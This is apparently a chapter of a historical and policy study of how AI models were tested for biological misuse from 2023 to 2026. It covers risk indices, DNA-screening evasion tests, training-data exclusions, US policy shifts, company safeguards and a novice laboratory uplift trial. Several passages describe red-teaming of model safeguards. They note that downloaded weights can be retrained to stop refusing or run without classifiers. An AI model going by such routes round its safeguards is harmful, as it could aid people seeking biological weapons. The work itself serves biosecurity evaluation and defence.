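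More than 100 people, many of them academic developers of these tools, tried to change this in 2024 by signing the statement *Responsible AI x Biodesign*. They promised to test their systems for safety and security problems before release and to work together on methods. Two of the Johns Hopkins article's authors signed it. The signatories did not specify which abilities would count as dangerous or how to test for them. Still, by signing, scientists outside the large AI companies accepted the principle of testing before release, about a year and a half after OpenAI began doing so.

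### An index of tools

The most systematic survey of design tools is the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published in September 2025. The researchers identified more than 1,000 tools and rated 57 of the most advanced. They placed 13 in the highest category of concern, and most of those were freely available.

Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues explain in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index rates each tool on how useful its abilities would be for misuse, how mature it is and how easily people can get it. Like the National Academies' 2018 ranking of synthetic biology, the index relies on existing knowledge, not new experiments. It can therefore show where to look first but can't establish that any tool would work for an attacker.

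The index doesn't name the tools it rated. That avoids giving attackers a list of tools to seek out, but it also prevents other researchers from checking the ratings. In a talk titled *Global Risk Index*, Zakaria (2026), one of the project's researchers, described design tools as "a different threat surface to LLMs" and called for structured monitoring. RAND has since started a follow-up, the *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

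The index can't be credited to one community, because both of the organizations behind it work on AI risk as well as biosecurity.

### Microsoft's test of DNA screening

In 2023, Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at Microsoft, and Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, began investigating the problem that many of NTI's experts had raised. They and their co-authors used freely available design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 potentially dangerous proteins, then checked whether four screening programs used by DNA sellers would flag them. They published the results in *Science* in October 2025.

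The programs missed many of the altered versions. After their makers updated them, they caught an average of 97 percent of the versions that seemed most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so the study did not establish how many of the versions, caught or missed, would have been harmful. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has also warned that current screening might fail to detect new sequences designed by AI.

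This was an unusual biological misuse test because the researchers used design tools as an attacker might, but mainly to examine the defense. It led to an immediate repair, which is seldom possible after tests of the design tools themselves. It also owes little to AI safety. Nicole Wheeler, who had co-written NTI's report, co-wrote the study, as did two of the experts NTI had interviewed, James Diggans of the DNA seller Twist Bioscience and Tessa Alexanian, who worked on biosecurity. Biosecurity specialists had worried about DNA screening for nearly two decades, so they might well have run a study like this even if there had been no AI safety researchers, provided that one of them knew how to use the design tools.

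### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Developers have also tried to limit what a design tool can learn. The academic team behind Evo, a model trained on DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. Within a few weeks of its release in 2024, other scientists had retrained the model on data from such viruses. They were working on a virus used in gene therapy and meant no harm, but they had shown how easily someone could undo the precaution. Pannu and colleagues concluded that excluding the genomes had done little to reduce the risk.

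The Arc Institute and its partners excluded the same kinds of virus from the training data for Evo 2, a much larger model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA and released in February 2025. This time they tested the effect with ProteinGym and found that Evo 2's predictions about proteins from human viruses were close to chance. The exclusion therefore worked on the model as released, but they also released the weights, so the lesson of the first Evo still applied.

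Leaving out this data has drawbacks. Carter and colleagues reported that pathogens account for an outsized share of the DNA and protein records in public databases. Some of the experts they consulted feared that restricting those records would hold back vaccine research and outbreak monitoring. NTI has since proposed managed access, under which developers would sort tools by risk and check that users of the riskier ones have a legitimate purpose. This would preserve more of the benefit than removing the data from every copy of a tool, but it works only if developers stop releasing their most dangerous tools for public download.

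### Exceptions on both sides

There are some large exceptions to the idea that biosecurity specialists preferred to test design tools. Esvelt's group at MIT and Gryphon's biologists tested chatbots in 2023, and SecureBio proposed testing them in 2024. All three had some connection to AI safety funding or an AI company, but Esvelt chose chatbots for his class when he could have chosen a design tool.

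Testers may have started with chatbots partly for practical reasons. A class of students without scientific training can question a chatbot in an hour, but could do very little with a protein design tool. Chatbots were also more familiar to officials. In February 2025, RAND and NTI held a workshop for about 25 experts alongside an international AI summit in Paris. According to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, the workshop was prompted partly by a poor understanding of what the most advanced AI models could do in biology.

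AI safety groups also paid attention to design tools. Pannu and colleagues cited an early 2024 analysis of biological models by Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. RAND researchers with AI safety funding reportedly helped with the 2023 executive order, which set a far lower reporting threshold for biological models than for others. Manlangit and colleagues worked on their policy dashboard with Apart Research, an AI safety organization.

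By 2025, the two communities were also issuing joint statements, including one on AI and the life sciences published by NTI (2025). Its signatories included Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins, Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Esvelt, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Anjali Gopal, who had led the MIT group's experiment with Llama 2, signed as an employee of Anthropic. After that, whether a document focuses on chatbots or design tools is very weak evidence of where its ideas came from. The documents from 2023 and early 2024 are better evidence, although Sandbrink's paper and NTI's interviews show that the two communities had already begun to mix.

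### Disagreement at the 2025 roundtable

In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization that atomic scientists founded in 1945, brought more than 50 experts together in Washington to discuss AI and biological risk. Its partner and funder was the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit best known for a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Participants included staff from two congressional offices and officials from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology.

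The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes three main positions:

- Several participants stressed that language models could make biological knowledge and problem-solving available to more people.
- Others were more concerned that design tools could raise the limit of what skilled attackers can do.
- A third group cautioned that tacit knowledge, poor data and the unpredictability of experiments still hold back both, so that confident claims about uplift are premature.

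The first two positions are essentially Sandbrink's distinction, and the third is the objection that Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had made for years. Two years of tests had not settled the disagreement. The organizers did not say who held which view, so the account can't show whether the split was between AI safety and biosecurity people.

The background papers do not seem to put either chatbots or biological design tools first. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute gave similar attention to chatbots, protein models, molecule design and laboratory automation. Yong-Bee Lim, a biosecurity specialist who had commented on the GPT-4 tests in 2023 and had since moved to the federation, gave two examples of progress in AI: a protein model and a test of chatbots' knowledge of virology. He wrote that experts within both biosecurity and AI disagreed about which risks were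 most likely or should come first.

Participants came closer to agreeing that testing was falling behind the models. One pointed out that the research guiding policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022. OpenAI's study of 100 people, which used GPT-4, fits that description. The first option on the federation's list was a government program that could measure uplift quickly and repeatedly, although the organizers stressed that participants had not endorsed the list.

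### Agents that use design tools

Some participants also questioned testing one model at a time. An AI agent, usually built on a language model, plans a task and carries it out with other software. An agent that could choose a design tool, run it and interpret the results might give a beginner abilities that previously took years of training. Testing the chatbot and the design tool separately would miss this effect, because the chatbot would be tested without the tool and the tool would be tested as if its user were already skilled.

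Sandbrink had foreseen this in 2023, and Pannu and colleagues complained the following year that no study had examined such combinations. AI companies have since taken up the subject through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) discusses the preliminary risks of agents that work with biological models and other specialized software. So companies that had tested only chatbots in early 2024 were considering design tools by July 2026, because their own products could now operate them.

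Agents also change who can do the testing. A biodefense laboratory can still download most design tools and test them on its own. But it needs the cooperation of the company that owns the best agent to test what that agent could do with those tools when its safeguards are off. Without that cooperation, the laboratory must use a weaker model that anyone can download.

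## 2025–2026: Biological testing after the change of US administration

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The change of administration was therefore a partial natural experiment on why the federal government tested AI models for biological misuse. If the testing depended on officials persuaded by AI safety arguments, it should have shrunk or stopped when they left, but it should have survived if biodefense and national-security officials wanted it for their own reasons.

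It did survive, although companies lost their duty to report test results to the government.

### A new name and a shorter list of risks

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to a House Science Committee (2026) background paper for a hearing, he asked CAISI to be the industry's main government contact for AI testing, compare American models with those of rival countries, and run unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the institute continued to cover chemical and biological weapons.

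The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), praises the revocation of Biden's order, which it says "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". It directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary AI risk framework. But it also warns that leading models could soon create new dangers to national security. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) singles out this passage for praise.

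The administration therefore kept some AI risks in its policy, including weapons, and dropped others. This suggests that biological testing had support among people who disliked much of the previous government's AI policy. It is weaker evidence that the testing did not depend on AI safety, because misinformation and bias were mainly the concerns of other critics of AI, many of whom thought that AI safety researchers exaggerated catastrophic risks. The plan also kept some of AI safety's own subjects, proposing a program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on understanding how AI systems work internally and keeping them under control.

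### The Action Plan's biosecurity provisions

Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who had led the four biosecurity organizations' response to the biotechnology commission in 2024, reviewed each of the plan's biological provisions in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. The table draws on the guide to compare them with Biden's order.

| Subject | Executive Order 14110, 2023 | AI Action Plan, 2025 |
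|---|---|---|
| Companies' own test results | Developers of the largest models had to report them | No duty to report |
| Government tests of AI models | Tasks for the Energy Department, NIST and others | CAISI leads, in partnership with developers and with agencies that know about biological risk |
| Secure facilities for trying out AI systems | Energy Department to plan and build them | Energy Department and National Science Foundation to invest in them |
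| Screening of DNA orders | A condition of federal research funding | The same condition, with enforcement instead of voluntary attestation |
| Suspicious buyers of DNA | No system for sellers to share data | Government and industry to design one |

The plan only recommends actions, so its effect depends on what agencies do with it, but its provisions on DNA are stricter than Biden's. Trump had already renewed the funding condition in May 2025, in Executive Order 14292, which was mainly about research that might make pathogens more dangerous. Many Republicans had wanted to restrict such research since the Covid-19 pandemic. DNA screening therefore had political support in the new administration that did not depend on concern about AI safety. As Harvard's Belfer Center points out, the existing American frameworks still do not bind every private seller, a gap that critics had noticed in 2023.

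The administration replaced mandatory reporting for AI models with voluntary cooperation, a change that probably matters most for biological design tools. The DNA model Evo 2, released a month after Trump took office, took about 2.25 × 10^24 operations to train, according to Hopkins. That is 22 times the threshold at which Biden's order required developers of biological models to report, but only about a fortieth of the threshold for general-purpose models. Hopkins wanted CAISI to work out which biological models deserved testing and approach their developers, since developers no longer had to come forward.

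She also warned CAISI against copying the companies, which she thought were running too many costly tests on too many kinds of biological harm. She thought CAISI should decide which outcomes would be worst, starting with pandemics, then identify the abilities that could lead to them and test only for those. Her own center had made the same argument about priorities in 2024.

### Who asked the new administration for testing

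Biosecurity organizations had lobbied for these provisions. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Hopkins (2025) called biosecurity "a good investment for national security and the market", an argument suited to an administration that disliked regulation. NTI asked the government to lead international work on AI safety and DNA screening, partly so that American companies would compete on equal terms with foreign ones. Hopkins later said that several of the plan's provisions, including government evaluations of biological risk, were among her center's main recommendations.

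The submissions show that two established biosecurity organizations were willing to argue for AI testing on security grounds to officials who had little sympathy for AI safety. However, both organizations had received Open Philanthropy money for years. The match between their requests and the policy also doesn't prove that the requests caused it, particularly since the previous government had a similar policy.

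AI safety groups also remained involved. In *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*, IAPS, a think tank on advanced AI, welcomed CAISI's evaluations and said it looked forward to continuing its work with the administration. So although a group of officials left and some terms fell out of use after the election, the people who had argued for testing under Biden could still argue for it under Trump.

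### What CAISI and the national laboratories tested

CAISI carried out the biological task it had inherited, continuing the kind of government testing that had begun with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. OpenAI gave CAISI and the British institute early access to GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, and reported that both had evaluated the model's biological and chemical capabilities and its safeguards. Anthropic also let the two institutes attack the filters it had built to stop Claude from helping with biological and chemical weapons.

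These accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in showing that governments had examined their products. CAISI's own first detailed evaluation, published in September 2025, covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with American models on performance, cost, security and censorship, but did not measure how much they could help someone make a biological weapon. A government worried mainly about competition with China would probably publish such a report first.

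The national laboratories also stayed involved after the change of administration. In November 2024 the institute had formed a taskforce on AI and national security with several departments and ten of the Energy Department's laboratories, and Lutnick's instructions kept the idea of working with other agencies on evaluations. Los Alamos published its pilot study with novices in December 2025, almost a year into Trump's term. It had paid for the study from its own discretionary research fund, so it did not need the White House to renew an order.

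### Why the experiment is imperfect

The main weakness of this natural experiment is that by the time it began, in January 2025, the government already had trained staff, test questions and agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Continuing a program takes much less conviction than starting one. An official who would never have thought of questioning a chatbot about pathogens in 2022 might readily approve of continuing the tests in 2025, especially since he would have had to explain any later attack if he had ended them.

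The companies' policies also stayed in place. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to test their models for catastrophic risks and to add protections if the results were bad enough. They made these promises mostly because of AI safety concerns, and the promises still applied after the US election. CAISI could therefore still get access to new models from developers that wanted outside testing. It would take a company refusing access to show whether national-security officials would have pressed for it themselves.

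Testing continued in 2025, which is good evidence that it no longer needed a government friendly to AI safety, but not much evidence about whether it had needed one at the start.

### When company tests began to trigger safeguards

In the same months, biological tests began to change how companies released their products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, with stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. Under the company's policy, these apply to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them as a precaution. It had ruled out this capability in earlier models but said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that Opus 4 had the capability.

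Part of the evidence was a small controlled trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had a version of Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 percent. The difference was much larger than RAND or OpenAI had found with 2023 models. Like those studies, the trial assessed only written plans, and its groups were too small to give a precise estimate.

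The new protections were classifiers and tighter security. The classifiers checked conversations as they happened and blocked a narrow range of dangerous answers about such weapons. The tighter security made it harder to steal the model's weights, which a thief could use to run Claude without the classifiers.

OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could use a web browser and other software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework. The framework reserves that level for models that give novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could provide such help. It still trained the model to refuse more requests, monitored conversations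 about biology and planned to suspend users who tried to misuse it. OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way in August.

The comparison with 2021 matters because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so a control group that uses the ordinary internet in 2026 already has some help from a language model. A fixed date keeps the comparison group from improving along with the models, but it is hard to apply because nobody can give a volunteer the internet of 2021.

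Both companies acted because they could not rule out a danger. In 2023 no one would act unless a test showed a risk, but from mid-2025 a company would add protections unless testing showed that its model was safe. The later rule makes sense when a missed danger could be catastrophic and a false alarm mostly annoys legitimate biologists. It also means that the new safeguards are not themselves evidence that the models were dangerous. By November 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic was warning that the next level in its policy was also becoming harder to rule out.

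Companies also came to rely on more specialized tests of whether their safeguards worked. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the AI security firm Gray Swan tests whether a new model will help with biological weapons in 50 scenarios, each describing an attacker stuck on one step. Graders award up to 18 points for an answer, and an attempt counts as successful at 13 points or more. The test measures how much help the model gives, so a model that tends to refuse could do well even if it were capable of giving dangerous help. An attacker with a copy of the weights could retrain such a model to stop refusing, as developers had done with Llama 2.

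### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

None of these decisions rested on a large experiment in which people did physical laboratory work. The first such experiment to be published came from Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

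The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had five tasks, which together modeled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence but used only harmless or low-risk materials. The organizers gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and participants had to choose their supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous answers. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

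The main measure, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with a model (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five without one (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.76).

This result supports only limited conclusions, since the internet group had just one more success than the model group. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to finish. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. Because so few people finished, the trial could detect only a very large effect. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed about 13, or 17 percent, for a statistically significant result. Even if models had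 doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

The results for individual tasks were somewhat more favorable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the model group succeeded, against 55 percent of the internet group (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the model group than of the internet group completed each step except the final step of assembling DNA.

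They then combined the evidence from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible effects. They estimated that having a language model made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data were therefore compatible with models making people anywhere from a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely to succeed. The estimated probability of any benefit was about 86 percent.

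For the three core tasks together, the same method gave a ratio of 1.32, even though fewer people with a model had finished than people without one. This can happen because better results on other tasks influence the method's estimate. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered. On the fairest reading, the models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little, and almost certainly did not turn most of them into capable laboratory workers within eight weeks.

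### What the trial means for the dispute over tacit knowledge

The trial's results offered some support to both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because a video can show how a skilled person moves and what healthy cells look like. Participants who had a model found it less helpful by the eighth week than in the second, while those without one became more convinced that a model would have helped them. These findings support skeptics such as Kathleen Vogel, who served on the trial's advisory board.

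But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although Hong and colleagues had expected this to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often recommended the wrong sequences and supplies. Experts can easily write this information down, so a better model could supply it without any hands-on experience.

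Some participants also used the models poorly. Two in five of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. But heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggested that novices may not know which questions to ask or when an answer is wrong, a problem the MIT group had also noticed in its test of Llama 2.

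The trial left out the early and late parts of a real attack. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory or obtain materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying out one continuous project. The models were about eight months old when the results appeared in February 2026. Hong and colleagues cautioned against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the Active Site trial. The Forum is the AI developers' industry body, and its *Latest from the FMF* describes Sentinel Bio as a nonprofit committed to preventing pandemics. The companies whose models were being tested therefore helped pay for the experiment, and they would benefit from a reassuring result. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which approved publication. According to Hong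 and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers also registered the main measure in advance and hid the groups from the judges, which made it harder for anyone to steer the outcome.

The trial can't be assigned to either community, because people from across the field contributed to it. One of its two senior authors, Luca Righetti, works at METR. Hong and colleagues thanked staff at SecureBio, RAND and six AI companies for help with its design and operations. One of those thanked was Anjali Gopal, formerly of the MIT group and now at Anthropic.

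### Turning threat analysis into test questions

While Active Site was studying novices, a group of terrorism researchers led by Gary Ackerman of the University at Albany was trying to write better questions for testing the models themselves. The group came from two American consultancies, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, and published three papers in December 2025 under the name Biothreat Benchmark Generation.

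Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, criticize earlier benchmarks for being long lists of unrelated questions. A model could fail three-quarters of such a list and still be dangerous if its correct answers together explain how to complete one important task. They also argue that earlier benchmarks give too little weight to attackers with modest skills, who are more likely to try, and to the non-biological parts of an attack, such as avoiding the police.

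Their remedy was to begin with the attacker's problem and work down to the question:

1. The team divided a bacterial attack into nine broad categories, from the decision to seek a weapon to avoiding discovery, and then into 27 smaller elements. Ten biosecurity experts reviewed the scheme.
2. The same experts listed what an attacker would have to do for each element. This produced 117 tasks.
3. Seven experts and eight people without a technical background in biology wrote questions that an attacker might ask while attempting each task. The team cut their 2,991 questions to 1,361 by removing duplicates, questions that were easy to answer without AI, and questions about terrorism in general.
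4. The team then wrote prompts, the exact wording to give a model. It drew on these questions, on role-playing exercises and on existing benchmarks.

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that this last stage produced more than 7,000 candidate questions, which the team reduced to 1,010. One of the main filters was whether a person could find the answer with ordinary search tools. The choice of questions therefore includes a rough comparison with the internet, but only an uplift study can show whether a person would do anything useful with the answers.

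Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tried the questions on an unnamed model that anyone can download. Fifteen experts each rated about 200 to 400 answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger to the public and how likely a user would be to accept them. Relying on experts is a serious drawback because it gives up the cheap marking by software that makes benchmarks attractive. The team accepted this drawback because multiple-choice questions can't test whether a long answer would help an attacker.

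The benchmark covers only bacteria and doesn't test agents that can operate biological design tools. Ackerman and colleagues also acknowledge a deeper limitation, that nobody who wrote the questions had ever planned a biological attack. Jonathan Tucker had warned biodefense officials about this problem, which he called "mirror-imaging", in 2004. The team tried to reduce it by including people without biological training, such as graduate students in terrorism studies, but they probably still don't think quite like terrorists.

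### Terrorism researchers with AI safety money

The authors' backgrounds are mostly in terrorism research. According to the University at Albany, Gary Ackerman studies how terrorists choose weapons and previously ran a program on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey. He also founded a division on unconventional weapons at START, a research consortium on terrorism at the University of Maryland. START lists his co-author Brandon Behlendorf as an expert on violent groups and on radiological and nuclear threats. Several of the experts who reviewed their scheme had worked for the FBI's weapons of mass destruction directorate, the intelligence agencies or the White House science office.

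Ackerman had also known the existential-risk community for a long time. A Future of Humanity Institute website on global catastrophic risks lists him as an expert, and he co-wrote the chapter on nuclear terrorism in the institute's 2008 book on the subject, which also contained Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on AI. He is an associate of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. In 2023 he and Zachary Kallenborn, a co-author of the benchmark, published an article asking whether terrorists could destroy humanity. Stone (2023) discussed the article with him in *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*.

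The first benchmark paper names no funder, but the Frontier Model Forum says its AI Safety Fund supported the project. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the fund's backers as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with philanthropies and donors that include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn is one of AI safety's longest-standing donors and helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. The fund also paid SecureBio to develop a test of whether models can solve practical virology problems.

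AI companies and AI safety donors were therefore paying these researchers for their expertise, a more established form of the arrangement Anthropic had made with Gryphon in 2023. Testing had also become a regular business for such firms. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) reports that Nemesys tested whether Amazon's models could help with radiological and nuclear materials, and that it runs uplift studies for various technology companies. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, includes another grant to Nemesys and one to Faculty AI for automated biosecurity red teaming.

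Ackerman had previously led more than ten large government-sponsored projects on terrorism, so he had official clients who might have paid for such a benchmark. It is unknown whether any of them did, because Ackerman and colleagues mention earlier experiments with AI models that they cannot describe for reasons of confidentiality and security. They also left the more sensitive parts of their scheme out of the published paper. Researchers can ask to see those parts if they have an established record of work in AI safety, but a career in biodefense would not by itself meet that condition.
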